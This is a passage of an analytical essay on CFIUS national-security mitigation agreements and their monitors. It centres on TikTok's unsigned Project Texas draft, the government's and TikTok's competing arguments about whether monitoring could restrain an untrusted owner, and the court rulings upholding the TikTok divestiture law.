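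If the investigators confirmed a mismatch, one clause would have let the agencies publish the finding when ByteDance failed to correct it or no correction was feasible in a reasonable time. The agencies would first have had to consult the security directors and give ByteDance at least two days to comment. They had no duty to publish, and users would not have learned about problems that ByteDance fixed. Still, the clause shows that negotiators can provide for some public disclosure in a confidential agreement.

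### The seven overseers

TikTok told its guests that CFIUS and six other bodies would oversee the plan. The table combines TikTok's description with the terms of the draft.

| Overseer | What it would check | Who would choose it | Whom it would tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS, through the monitoring agencies | Compliance with the whole agreement | The government | Congress, through regular reports on its agreements |
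| Oracle | Data crossing the boundary, source code, moderation and recommendations | Named in the draft; TikTok could replace it only with the agencies' consent | USDS, CFIUS and the monitor, within one day for critical threats |
| Source code inspector | The code, independently of Oracle | USDS and Oracle, unless the agencies objected | The agencies and the monitor, with copies to the companies and Oracle |
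| Data deletion auditor | Whether TikTok had erased old US user data from its servers in Virginia and Singapore | TikTok and ByteDance, unless the agencies objected | The agencies, within three days of finishing |
| Cybersecurity auditor | The security of the US platform, once | TikTok hired the firm | CFIUS |
| Third-party monitor | Daily compliance with the agreement | The company, with government approval | CFIUS |
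| Third-party auditor | Compliance each year, if CFIUS asked | The company, with government approval | CFIUS |

TikTok or its parent would pay for every overseer except the government, which makes the number of overseers less reassuring. Oracle had a particular conflict of interest because it would earn hosting fees from the customer whose code it inspected, and it would lose business if a finding led to a shutdown. The draft barred TikTok and ByteDance from holding a stake in Oracle and from giving Oracle new shares or a say in running their companies. It also required them to fund Oracle's work properly, and required Oracle to tell the agencies if it lacked the money to do the job. These terms made it harder for TikTok to put pressure on Oracle, but Oracle would still have an interest in keeping the account.

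The source code inspector had better protection. The draft required the companies to put the money for its work in escrow every year, so they could not withhold payment after a bad report. It also made the agencies "third-party beneficiaries" of the inspector's contract, which would generally let them enforce it in court without being a party to it. Other agreements could easily copy both terms, which would partly fix the weakness in the usual arrangement, where the monitor's contract is only with the company it watches.

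### What the monitor could do

TikTok's monitor would have had some power to block decisions, which the monitor at Momentus apparently lacked. USDS could not have signed a contract with a new supplier of sensitive services unless the monitor accepted it. The monitor could also have asked ByteDance to change its source code if compliance required it, and ByteDance would have had three days to respond with a plan.

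The monitor could have attended every USDS board meeting but not voted. It would have seen the papers at least a day ahead, except in emergencies, and the full minutes within a week. It would also have had the right to enter the transparency centers. If it discovered that protected data had reached ByteDance among the exempt files, it would have had to tell the agencies within a day.

The monitor would also have received most of the other overseers' reports, and being able to compare these independent reports was probably the best feature of the design. Suppose Oracle blocked a strange transfer on Monday and told the monitor on Tuesday. If USDS's security officer had reported nothing by Wednesday, the monitor would know that either the officer had missed the transfer or somebody was keeping quiet.

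The draft also required USDS to write its data privacy and cybersecurity program in coordination with the monitor, which would have put the monitor in the awkward position of later judging whether the program worked. Ankura's monitors describe the same mix of advice and testing in their own work.

The agencies would have had to respond quickly, because under many clauses their silence would have counted as consent once a deadline had passed. They would have had 14 days to object to a source code inspector, 21 days for a director, 30 days for the cybersecurity program and 45 days for Oracle's contract. Much of this work would have arrived within months of signing. Probably few other agreements have contained so many deadlines of this kind.

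### Who could switch TikTok off

The draft gave Oracle a way to suspend the app. If ByteDance refused to make a code change or missed the deadline for it, Oracle would first look for another way to keep TikTok compliant. If it found none, it would give ByteDance two to four days' notice and then cut off some or all US users. ByteDance could prevent this by fixing the problem or getting a waiver from the agencies. A majority of USDS's security directors could also overrule Oracle, but they had to give the agencies a detailed explanation.

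The government would have had its own power to temporarily suspend TikTok in the United States. In its 2024 lawsuit, TikTok described this as a "shut-down option" that the government could use if the company broke the agreement in specified ways.

The threat of a shutdown would have been much stronger than the threat of a fine. ByteDance could absorb a penalty of a few million dollars, but a week without American users would cost it advertising revenue and drive video makers to its competitors. The threat was probably too strong for small breaches, though. Officials would hardly shut down an app that millions of people used because a report arrived two days late, so the agencies would still have needed lesser penalties for ordinary failures.

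### What it would cost

TikTok estimated that USDS would cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run. The company would often have to hire two people for the same function, one at USDS and one in the global business. In its May 2024 lawsuit, TikTok said it had already spent more than $2 billion. These figures all come from TikTok, which wanted to show that it had made a serious effort.

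The plan also had technical drawbacks. Some data would have to travel further, which tends to slow an app, and TikTok admitted that performance would probably suffer. USDS could not use much of TikTok's worldwide data to train its recommendation system.

Very few companies could afford this. Momentus, which is much smaller, had the same four compliance roles but no duplicate company or cloud provider inspecting all its code. Project Texas shows how far a very rich company might go to keep a valuable market, and is a poor guide to what the government could demand of a typical one.

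### What TikTok built without a signature

TikTok did not need the government's permission to reorganise itself or hire contractors, so it went ahead with those parts of the plan. The next table shows TikTok's account of its progress by May 2024, according to Perault.

| Part of the plan | State in May 2024 | Did it need a signed agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| USDS | More than 2,000 staff, up from about 700 in January 2023; the personnel department was still moving | No |
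| Oracle's hosting | Every US user's app connected to a version of TikTok in Oracle's systems | No |
| Oracle's code review | Under way at centers in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia | No |
| Source code inspectors | TikTok planned to use three firms, which it had not named publicly | Only for government approval |
| Protective software around the app, to limit and record what it sends | Unfinished | No |
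| Deletion of old US data held abroad | Unfinished, as was the audit | No |
| Cybersecurity audit | The firm had completed a first assessment | No |
| Off switch | Oracle could stop all data flows | Only for the government's right to order its use |
| Independent board for USDS | TikTok had submitted names, but the government had approved none | Yes |
| Government vetting of staff | Absent; TikTok did its own background checks | Yes |
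| Oracle's risk reports to the government | Absent | Yes |
| Third-party monitor | Absent | Yes |
| Annual auditor | Absent | Yes |

TikTok had built most of what it needed to separate the two businesses, but almost none of the oversight that would have let the government check the separation. Oracle could inspect the code and watch the data, but no agency had agreed to receive its warnings. Much of the design depended on a monitor's duty to report to the government, and that duty never existed. When press reports described continued access to Americans' data from China, the agencies had no monitor to confirm or refute them.

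Voluntary controls also have a weaker legal basis. TikTok could change them without anyone's approval, and CFIUS could not fine it for breaking an unsigned agreement. The Federal Trade Commission could still pursue TikTok for deceiving consumers if the company broke its public promises about data. The Stored Communications Act also bars technology companies, in most cases, from giving the contents of users' accounts to foreign governments. But these laws help only once someone has evidence of a breach, and finding that evidence was to be the job of the monitor the agreement would have required.

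Although the government refused to sign the agreement, TikTok could have closed some gaps on its own. It could have finished deleting old data and let respected outsiders examine its systems and publish their findings. Perault asked whether TikTok would consider more reviewers, such as Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that had published an analysis of TikTok's code in 2021. The company replied that it was looking at options for more auditors and had not decided.

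## The case that monitored agreements are worth having

The government never signed TikTok's agreement, but it keeps more than 200 others in force. John Demers, who helped run the system as assistant attorney general for national security, said in July 2020 that far fewer deals would clear CFIUS and Team Telecom without effective monitoring by both the government and the companies. Cook and colleagues, who quote him and sell monitoring themselves, add that monitors make some deals possible that security risks would otherwise rule out.

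The fullest argument from outside the business came from three professors who study cybersecurity, data and internet governance. In *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae*, Aaronson, Edgar and Klein (2024) urged the Supreme Court to rule against the TikTok law, arguing that the draft agreement dealt with the same risks while restricting speech less. They said that no one but themselves and their lawyers had contributed money to the brief.

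### A narrower remedy than a ban

A ban stops a whole deal to prevent one kind of harm. Suppose a Dutch company wants to buy the only American maker of a sensor that the Navy needs, and officials worry that the new owner will close the factory. A promise to keep supplying the sensor for ten years would address that worry. A ban would too, but the American owners would lose their buyer.

Treasury officials present agreements as one of several tools, along with the President's power to block or unwind a deal. Paul Rosen (2024) gave the Senate an example of that power in *Advancing National Security through Export Controls, Investment Security, and the Defense Production Act*. Earlier that year, President Biden had ordered MineOne, a Chinese cryptocurrency mining company, to give up land near a military installation in Wyoming. The problem was the land's location, so a promise about the company's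 conduct would have done little to address it.

The choice is not always so clear. In 2025 CFIUS again reviewed a deal that a president had prohibited earlier that year, and this time it adopted an agreement. The deal appears to be the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. The risk probably changed little in those few months, so reasonable officials may disagree about whether conditions are enough.

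This argument holds only if officials can separate the risk from the rest of the business and the company earns more by keeping its promise than by breaking it. Supply agreements usually meet both conditions, because the company promises to keep selling something. According to GAO, they made up almost half of the agreements the Defense Department was monitoring at the end of 2022.

TikTok was a harder case, since the data and the recommendation system were the business. Aaronson and colleagues argued that a ban would protect Americans less than the agreement would, because users would move to apps that collect similar data and have no outside company guarding them as Oracle would have guarded TikTok. They also argued that American ownership does not keep data safe. In 2015 Chinese hackers took about 22 million records from the government's personnel office, including the security clearance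 files of Aaronson and Edgar. The professors are right about that, but ByteDance would have kept writing TikTok's software, so it would not have had to break in as a hacker does.

They also argued that when a law restricts speech, the government must explain why a milder measure would not work as well. The appeals court had noted that the government never denied the agreement would reduce its concerns "to some extent". CFIUS applies a different test and may accept an agreement only if it resolves the security concerns. A court could therefore treat an agreement that removes most of a risk as a serious alternative to a ban, even though CFIUS could not accept it.

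### Access that outsiders cannot get

A monitor with rights written into an agreement is much better placed to examine a company than a journalist or an invited auditor. A journalist who investigates TikTok depends on employees willing to leak. An auditor invited by the company sees what the company chooses to show, and the company can end the invitation. TikTok's monitor could have read board papers and entered the sites that held the source code. Aaronson and colleagues concluded that the government would have had more visibility into TikTok than into any other social network in the United States.

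That seems correct as a description of the design. But Christopher Simpkins, a former Justice Department lawyer who gave evidence for TikTok, said the agreement would work "if implemented as written", and the argument depends heavily on that condition. The professors also overstated how strict the design was. They wrote that code could not run if it failed inspection, but the draft let server software run before Oracle had finished inspecting it.

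Access also depends on having a monitor, which most of the agreements in GAO's sample did not require. The monitor then needs the skill to understand what it sees. Rosen said in 2023 that CFIUS was relying more on monitors and auditors, especially in complex deals. JD Supra's *Five Key Takeaways from the 2023 CFIUS* (2023) reports that the committee was also widening the pool of firms and improving how it vetted, selected and replaced them. A larger pool should make it easier for officials to dismiss a weak monitor, because another firm could take over.

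### Room to admit mistakes

A company that finds a flaw in its security has good reasons not to disclose it. Customers may leave, shareholders may sue, and an attacker may exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it. CFIUS's legal duty of confidentiality reduces these risks.

Officials expect a lot of candour in return. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard in *Treasury's 2024 Annual CFIUS Conference Highlights Final Rule Enhancing Monitoring and Enforcement*, a company that notices a possible violation should tell its monitoring agencies immediately, even if the violation is minor and the company does not yet know exactly what happened. Few companies would willingly send such incomplete reports if they could be made public.

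CFIUS agreements are generally confidential, so a company can nearly always count on confidentiality. To report its own violation, it also has to expect better treatment for confessing than for hiding, which is less certain. Treasury officials told GAO that the agencies are more likely to settle for a repair plan or a warning letter if a company reports its own violation, cooperates fully and has otherwise committed few or minor breaches. That should encourage honest companies to report accidents. Confidentiality does little to encourage a company that broke its promise deliberately, because confessing would still expose its bad faith to the agencies.

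There is also less need to hide a weakness from attackers once the company has repaired it, so this part of the argument supports delaying disclosure better than permanent secrecy.

### Catching problems between audits

Security often weakens through small exceptions. For example, an engineer gets access to a database during an emergency, and nobody removes it afterwards. If someone checks the access list once a year, unneeded access will last about six months on average. Monthly checks would cut that to about two weeks. Cook and colleagues argue that continuous oversight is particularly valuable where a company holds a lot of sensitive data or technology, because a single theft can do irreparable harm.

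The timing of violations supports the case for monitored agreements. Treasury officials told GAO that violations typically occur early in an agreement, while the company is still writing its policies and fitting them into its business. An auditor who first arrives after a year would be too late to correct many of these mistakes as they happen.

Government staff could not easily provide the same presence. The Defense Department aims to give each case officer about 15 agreements, and an officer with that many cannot regularly read every company's access records. Aaronson and colleagues pointed out that USDS and Oracle would have done most of the monitoring under the TikTok draft. The professors expected that noncompliance would "either jump out" or be reported by USDS or Oracle. That was optimistic, since private instructions to a manager leave no record.

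Even the people who sell monitoring do not recommend it everywhere. Cook and colleagues say that monitors are "not a panacea" and list the circumstances in which they help most:

- a foreign buyer that presents a relatively high risk
- large amounts of sensitive data or technology
- a company with little experience of security compliance
- an organisation spread over many places or built from several older companies

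Rosen likewise acknowledged that monitors burden companies and said CFIUS tried to impose them only when necessary. In *Keynote Remarks by Assistant Secretary Feddo* (2020), his predecessor, Thomas Feddo, called them "another layer of oversight" for agreements where they were appropriate. CFIUS does not publish how many agreements it considers appropriate for monitors.

### The threat to reopen the deal

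A company that breaks its agreement can be fined, and a material violation can also end the safe harbor that protects the deal. The risk of losing that protection might deter cheating. Suppose a foreign owner could make $20 million by secretly using its subsidiary's data, but would lose $1 billion if the government forced it to sell the subsidiary. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of discovery and a forced sale were above 2 percent. A monitor makes discovery more likely, and the government's power to reopen the deal increases the amount the owner could lose.

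Officials have to be willing to use that power, however. GAO explains that CFIUS can reopen a case over a violation only if it determines that no other enforcement mechanism is appropriate, and the agencies usually start by asking the company to fix the problem. The threat of losing the whole business therefore matters mainly for breaches so serious that no other remedy would be enough.

The draft TikTok agreement would have given the government a faster sanction, the power to suspend the app. Government lawyers objected that officials would need to learn of a threat in time to act. Aaronson and colleagues replied that the rest of the agreement existed to give officials that warning. If so, the suspension power depended on the monitoring, and supporters cannot count it as a separate safeguard against threats the monitor misses.

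The calculation also assumes that the owner is free to choose. If its own government orders it to hand over data, refusing may hurt it more than losing its American business, so even a high chance of discovery might not deter it.

### Most of the investors are reportedly from allied countries

The nationality of the investors gives a rough indication of how often a company would lose more by cheating than by complying. In *After the mitigation boom* (November 2025), the law firm Freshfields reported that most active CFIUS agreements are with investors from America's longstanding partners and allies. It said this was because CFIUS has generally believed that Chinese parties cannot be relied on to comply. Freshfields, which advises foreign investors, gave no figure. GAO analysed the agreements by country but left the results out of its public report because Treasury considered them sensitive,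 so outsiders cannot check the claim.

It is plausible that CFIUS avoids signing agreements with Chinese companies, but the fact that allied investors hold most of the agreements does not alone prove it. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese acquirers filed 87 notices with CFIUS, more than those of any other country, but acquirers from Japan, Canada, France, Germany and Britain together filed about 220. Allied investors might well hold most of the agreements even if the committee trusted everyone equally.

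An investor from an allied country may still need a security agreement because of its ties to China. According to Freshfields, Chinese investment had largely stopped by 2020 or 2021, and CFIUS turned to indirect risks from China. A German buyer, for instance, might have a factory in Shanghai or a Chinese partner with an interest in the American technology. From 2021 to 2023, the share of cases that CFIUS cleared with conditions rose from 10 to 15 percent, while the number of Chinese filings fell. Chris Pilkerton, in *Assistant Secretary Chris Pilkerton's Remarks at ACI CFIUS Conference*, has since promised to ease investment from allies that have "verifiable distance and independence from foreign adversaries".

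A monitor is well suited to verifying that kind of distance. The German buyer wants to keep its American business and probably gains little from letting its technology reach a rival, so its interests mostly align with the monitor's task. Allied investors can still pose risks, however. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 warns that countries with closer ties to the United States have also used cyber espionage to obtain American technology.

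The supporters' arguments are therefore strongest for what seems to be the typical agreement. But if CFIUS seldom signs agreements with owners it distrusts, it has had few chances to learn whether a monitor can restrain such an owner, and officials could infer little about ByteDance from a good record with Japanese and French companies.

### What supporters count as success

The most visible successes are deals that went ahead because the agreements made them acceptable to the government. The law firm Dechert, in *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), counts 92 cases that CFIUS cleared with mitigation from 2022 to 2024, and the committee's figure for 2025 brings the total to 107. The totals do not show how many of the companies later kept their promises, or how many would have behaved well without conditions.

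CFIUS also calls the work of monitors and auditors "critical" for identifying gaps in companies' procedures and devising improvements. The public examples are modest, and some do not involve a monitor. Energy Department officials, for instance, told GAO that they had required more training and better internal controls after violations that were unintentional but worrying.

Supporters can also count agreements that the government ended because it no longer needed them. Feddo said in 2020 that CFIUS was closing roughly ten a year, and the number has since more than doubled. These closures are hard to interpret because many of the usual reasons for ending an agreement, such as the sale of the foreign owner's stake, are unrelated to how well the monitoring worked. Newer laws also now do some of what the agreements did. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have restricted transactions that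 would give countries of concern large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. Freshfields calls many older agreements "zombies" and argues that they should have ended already.

The best evidence for monitors would be thefts they prevented, but the public seldom hears about those. CFIUS cannot normally publish them, and a company has little to gain by announcing that its data nearly reached a foreign government. Momentus, by contrast, could safely publicise the end of its agreement because the news reflected well on it. Many successes also go unnoticed even by the monitor, as when an engineer decides not to copy a file because the monitor reads the logs.

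Members of Congress also have trouble judging the results. In August 2025 the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter asking GAO for a more comprehensive study, including of whether the compliance mechanisms work. CFIUS had by then used mitigation agreements for more than two decades.

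## The case that monitoring cannot make an untrusted owner safe

In July 2024, the government publicly explained why it had rejected TikTok's draft agreement, as part of its defense of the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the US market. David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave the reasons in a sworn declaration. Christopher Simkins, the former department lawyer who gave evidence for TikTok, replied less than three weeks later. Both statements appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, which collects the evidence in the case. The government blacked out the classified parts of Newman's declaration, including several paragraphs on why it did not trust ByteDance.

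After studying the August 2022 draft for about six months, officials told ByteDance on March 6, 2023, that it did not address the risks. They could support only a sale of the US business to a trusted buyer, with software development moved out of China. Newman's main objections were that officials would have seen too little of the activity in China, could not have monitored compliance well enough to deter breaches, would have relied on a US unit too dependent on ByteDance, and would still have had to let some of Americans' data go to China.

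Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. From January 19, 2025, it barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The sale had to end any cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data. The law therefore ruled out the supervised relationship with ByteDance that Project Texas depended on.

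### What officials could not see

Newman described five Chinese laws that together give the state access to data held by Chinese companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires companies to share information with the government. All five forbid people and organisations to reveal such requests. A ByteDance manager in Beijing who received one could not lawfully have told TikTok's monitor about it, whatever the agreement required. The monitor would have seen only what happened at the American end, such as a file leaving Oracle's cloud.

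Newman compared this with the simpler case of a Chinese company investing in an American business near a sensitive military base. CFIUS could bar Chinese citizens from the site, have an outside firm check identification at the gate, and require a logbook and a video recording of the entrance. An inspector could then compare the logbook with the video to tell whether a barred person went in, without needing to know why. Newman argued that at TikTok, permitted and forbidden conduct would have looked the same from outside. For example, a ByteDance request for engineering data to fix a fault would look no different if an intelligence officer also wanted the data.

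He added that the government lacked the resources to check compliance itself. Kevin Vorndran, the head of counterintelligence at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), said the bureau had no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring these agreements and helped only when a monitoring agency asked.

Simkins replied that the draft left most of this work to Oracle and the other outside overseers, and that TikTok would pay for it. That is a good answer to the complaint about resources, but it does not address the secret requests, because Oracle's engineers would have known no more than the FBI about a request made in Beijing.

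### Two billion lines of code

ByteDance told the government in 2022 that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines. Windows has about 50 million, by Newman's figures. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if nobody changed it, and ByteDance changed it regularly. The draft gave Oracle only 180 days for its first review.

Over three years, 2 billion lines come to about 1.8 million a day. The 180-day limit would have required about 11 million a day, six times as many. If each engineer read one line every second for eight hours without a break, Oracle would have needed almost 390 engineers working every day of the week to meet that limit.

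Nobody proposed to do it that way. Simkins pointed out that the 2 billion lines covered all the software on TikTok's servers as well as the phone apps. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1 percent of the total. At the 180-day pace, that is about 100,000 lines a day, which four of the same tireless engineers could read. He also described how companies usually review large programs:

- Automated scanners search the code for security weaknesses.
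- Other tools compare any open-source code with the public originals and flag the differences.
- Engineers read selected parts themselves.
- They run the finished program in a secure environment and watch what it does.
- After the first review, they compare each update with the code they have already checked.

Simkins said he had set up reviews of systems at least as large while representing the Justice Department on CFIUS. TikTok's lawyers had hired him, but his account of normal practice is credible, and Newman's declaration did not discuss these methods. Newman was right that a perfect review was impossible, but this is true of most large software.

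Oracle's two figures may be compatible if the three years meant a full review of every line and the 180 days allowed for these shortcuts. It is harder to tell whether the shortcuts would have found something a government wanted to hide. Scanners are best at finding familiar kinds of mistake. A skilled programmer could disguise a deliberate weakness as an honest error in an obscure part of the code, and reviewers might well miss it. The number of lines is little help in estimating how likely that was.

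### Data without names

Newman also argued that removing names from data does not protect the people in it. In 2018 a fitness app published a world map of its users' movements without naming them, and researchers quickly used it to locate military sites. A year later, *New York Times* writers combined anonymised phone locations with public information to track military officials as they drove home. According to a 2019 study, 15 demographic details would identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset.

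This evidence is strong, but much of it is irrelevant. As Simkins noted, the draft counted anonymised user data as protected, so the ordinary exceptions did not cover it. The exceptions did cover hashed (scrambled) usernames, phone numbers and email addresses.

A computer can easily produce a hash but cannot easily recover the original from it. Simkins wrote that doing so without the secret key is exceptionally difficult, even for a government. Phone numbers are easier to recover with the key, because there are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers and a computer could hash them all and look for matches. ByteDance might have needed the key to recognise which users to send to the American system. Even if it had recovered a number this way, it would have learned only that the number belonged to an American user, which is much less than the user's location or messages.

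The two men also disagreed about how TikTok would train its recommendation system. Newman wrote that ByteDance would never agree to stop sending Americans' data to Beijing for this purpose. Simkins replied that under the draft, training would take place in Oracle's American cloud, with USDS in control. The draft's general ban on sending protected data to ByteDance supports Simkins. Newman may have meant that ByteDance would not obey the ban, which is an objection to the company rather than to the draft's terms.

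Some protected data would still have reached ByteDance lawfully. Newman listed the situations in which the draft allowed this, including suicide attempts, terrorism, international fraud and lawsuits. Simkins answered that the government would have approved the rules for each situation and that USDS would have released the data, so ByteDance could not have taken it on its own. These controls would have limited how much data ByteDance received, but not what it did afterwards with, say, the private messages in a lawsuit file.

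### Whether USDS would resist its parent

In December 2022, while officials were still studying the draft, *Forbes* reported that ByteDance had fired four internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists through their IP addresses, which indicate a device's approximate location. Newman cited this as evidence that ByteDance's staff still had considerable access to US operations after the creation of USDS.

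He also drew on interviews with people who knew TikTok's operations. They said employees had sent each other significant amounts of restricted US user data through Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system, which ran on servers in China. One search tool in Lark reportedly let staff in the US and China collect user information in bulk based on users' views on subjects such as abortion, gun control and religion. ByteDance's negotiators had said they intended USDS to keep using Lark.

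Simkins replied that all this happened without a signed agreement, so it could not show how USDS would behave under one. The limits on protected data would have applied to Lark too, and he found no sign in the record that officials had asked ByteDance to exclude it. He added that the Defense Department has long allowed foreign-owned companies to do classified work if government-approved Americans sit on their boards. That model usually gives the foreign parent at least one seat, but the draft agreement went further and would have given ByteDance none on the USDS board.

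Newman thought the comparison was misleading. A company with classified contracts will lose them if it breaks the rules, so its desire for profit gives it a reason to comply. Simkins said the government had also used such boards in scores of cases where it had negative intelligence about the parent company. Outsiders cannot check either account against the files. But Newman was right about the incentive, since USDS had no comparable government contracts to lose and would have depended on TikTok for funding.

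Newman predicted that USDS staff would give in to Chinese demands even if they knew where the demands came from. The public part of his declaration contains no evidence about the staff, and an American employee who answers to an independent board would have good reasons to refuse. A disguised request seems more dangerous. If an engineer in Beijing asks for a technical report and gives a plausible reason, the American colleague who sends it may not realize there was any reason to refuse.

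One of Newman's examples did involve a promise that already bound the company. In June 2024 the Federal Trade Commission sent the Justice Department a complaint that TikTok and ByteDance had violated a children's privacy law, despite a 2019 settlement. This is better evidence than the Lark messages about how ByteDance treats its commitments. However, it was still an accusation, and the commission made its referral more than a year after officials rejected the draft.

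### The limits of the temporary stop

The government could have suspended TikTok only for certain breaches. Newman said most of these would have been obvious failures, such as refusing to set up USDS, not paying Oracle or running unreviewed code. An intelligence agency's belief that China was reading Americans' data would not have been enough on its own. Suspension also required several steps, and ByteDance could have contested each of them, in court if necessary.

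Simkins considered the power much stronger than that. The listed breaches included running unreviewed code for the recommendation system and failing to control access to protected data. The monitoring agencies alone would have decided whether a breach had occurred, and the stop would have had to take effect within three days. If ByteDance refused, the agencies could have told Oracle to cut off ByteDance's users. Simkins knew of no other CFIUS agreement that let the government impose such a large remedy on its own.

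The stop was a real sanction, and negotiators could have lengthened the list of breaches that triggered it, but it depended on monitoring to reveal those breaches in time. Newman also doubted that agents of the Chinese state would fear American fines or prosecution.

### Influence through ordinary features

Newman argued that China could still have influenced what Americans watched even if Oracle had checked every line of code and found nothing wrong. TikTok's employees can manually boost a video's reach, a practice known as "heating", and viewers cannot tell which videos have been heated. The company might heat popular videos to sell more valuable advertising, but an employee could also heat a video that suits the Chinese government. The software is identical in both cases, so no review of the code could reveal why a video was heated.

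Studying the videos that users see would not necessarily reveal improper influence either. Newman imagined that a foreign adversary invades an American ally, and TikTok's users begin to see many videos criticising the alliance. They might be seeing these videos because the videos are popular, because TikTok's staff consider them newsworthy, or because China asked for them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) argued that nobody could tell in real time whether the app's output reflected improper influence by looking at that output.

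Sri Srinivasan, one of the judges who later heard the case, suggested that China could spread anti-Chinese videos to create an impression of American hostility and so justify something it already wanted to do. An auditor looking for pro-Chinese bias would find the opposite and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Simkins answered that heating can be traced because each promotion campaign has an identification number. Under the draft, USDS would have had to approve each campaign before Americans saw the videos, and the government could have called for an audit at any time. Together with the policy checks by Oracle and the monitor, these controls would probably have caught a ByteDance employee who tried to promote a video without permission.

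These controls would have worked less well against a campaign that USDS had approved without knowing its purpose. Suppose the policy allows staff to promote newsworthy videos, and a USDS editor approves 40 newsworthy videos about the cost of defending an ally. If the monitor asks why, the editor may truthfully say that a colleague abroad recommended them because they were doing well in other countries. The monitor would have complete records and an honest answer, but still wouldn't know whether the colleague was acting for the Chinese government.

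More engineers or a longer deadline for the code review would not have solved this problem. A stricter rule might have helped, such as banning heating in the United States or barring anyone outside USDS from suggesting videos. An auditor could have checked either rule without judging anyone's motives, though TikTok would have lost a useful commercial tool. But ByteDance would still have designed the recommendation system, and many of its design choices could have had both a business reason and a political effect.

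### Why mitigation needs trust

Newman concluded that no agreement can work without a basic level of trust. The company keeps the data and technology, and officials rely on it every day to guard them. If officials do not trust the company, they cannot be confident that monitoring would reveal deliberate evasion. He wrote that the agencies on CFIUS sign mitigation agreements only where this trust exists, and that it did not exist with ByteDance.

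Simkins considered this a mistake in the analysis. He assumed for the sake of argument that the threat from ByteDance was high, and asked how the company could do harm if every clause of the agreement were in force. In his view, the controls would have made abuse so difficult, or so limited in scope, that the remaining risk was acceptable. An agreement would be of little use if it worked only with companies that would have behaved well anyway.

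How much trust an agreement needs depends on what the company promises. The investor in Newman's military-base example was Chinese, yet the gate, the logbook and the camera would have worked even if the investor was dishonest. His own example therefore suggests that he overstated the general rule. Officials need to trust the company mainly when a monitor can see what the company does but not why, as was the case with much of TikTok's ordinary business.

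Newman named other circumstances that make distrust harder to overcome. One is a fast-changing industry, where a monitor who understands this year's product may not understand next year's. Another is an open-ended agreement. Officials have to watch a distrusted owner for only a year if it has promised to sell by then, but they would have had to watch ByteDance for as long as it owned TikTok. The app also had about 170 million American users, so a single undetected failure could have affected far more people than a breach at most companies.

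A judgment about trust is hard for outsiders to test. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied on what ByteDance and TikTok had done in other countries in response to Chinese demands, and said that the lack of evidence of manipulation in the United States might reflect its own limited ability to monitor the app. That position is reasonable, but it left TikTok little chance to earn trust through a clean record.

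### What the courts decided

On December 6, 2024, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland*, rejecting TikTok's argument that it violated the First Amendment. The majority assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied. Under that test, the government may not restrict speech if a milder measure would achieve its goals equally or almost equally well. TikTok offered the draft agreement as the milder measure.

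After two years of talks and dozens of meetings, officials had concluded that the agreement would not reduce the government's concerns enough. The judges had "no doubt" that it would reduce them to some extent, but said they could neither "fault nor second guess" the government on whether it had the visibility, resources and trust the agreement required.

TikTok had asked for further proceedings to settle the disputed facts. The D.C. Circuit replied that the two sides disagreed about judgment, not facts. It applied this to the code review, the anonymised data, the independence of USDS and the temporary stop, and said the result would be the same even if TikTok were right about every supposed factual dispute. The court's description fits the code review well, since both sides knew about the 180-day limit and disagreed about whether the review would be good enough. It fits the anonymised data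 less well, because whether the draft allowed such data to leave the country depends on what the draft said, and the court did not address Simkins's reading of it.

The court also saw a constitutional problem with the agreement because it would have given government officials a continuing role in a major communications platform, including the power to suspend it. A sale would avoid this problem. Anyone who prefers an agreement because it restricts speech less has to weigh that risk.

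Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have used a less demanding test. Under it, the law could stand as long as it was not substantially broader than necessary, even if a milder measure, such as TikTok's agreement, would have been adequate.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before it took effect. The vote was 9–0, with separate opinions from Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The unsigned opinion accepted that Congress had found a sale necessary to address "well-supported" security concerns (quoted in Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*, 2025). The justices relied on concerns about Chinese data collection (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown*, 2025). They said TikTok's size, its exposure to foreign control and the sensitive data it collected justified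 treating it differently from other companies.

Neither ruling found that monitoring had failed. No monitor appointed under the agreement ever worked at TikTok, so the judges had no results to examine. The appeals court decided that the government was entitled to reject the agreement, not whether the agreement would have worked. The court deferred so heavily to officials on national security that it might also have upheld a decision to sign it. It called its conclusion "fact-bound" and relied only on the public evidence, so the blacked-out paragraphs did not decide the case.

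### The Chinese telephone companies

The D.C. Circuit compared TikTok's case to *Pacific Networks*, which it had decided in 2023. In that case, the FCC had revoked the authorisations of two companies that the Chinese government controlled through a chain of foreign affiliates. The FCC feared that China could use the companies' access to US communications to spy on Americans or to disrupt and misroute traffic. It also found that the companies had not been candid or trustworthy, and that this made any mitigation agreement too risky. The court upheld the decision, in part because the US government could not fully monitor compliance or reliably detect secret, state-backed evasion.

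The 2022 decision in *China Telecom (Americas)* also supports the argument. A Chinese government body owned most of the company's parent, and the court agreed that China could exert significant influence over the American subsidiary. The FCC did not have to wait for harm before revoking the company's authorisation. Federal agencies had already accused China Telecom of breaking its letter of assurance, and a new agreement would have required them to rely on the company's promises again. Under the process the court described, agencies may recommend revocation when they conclude that the risks cannot be mitigated.

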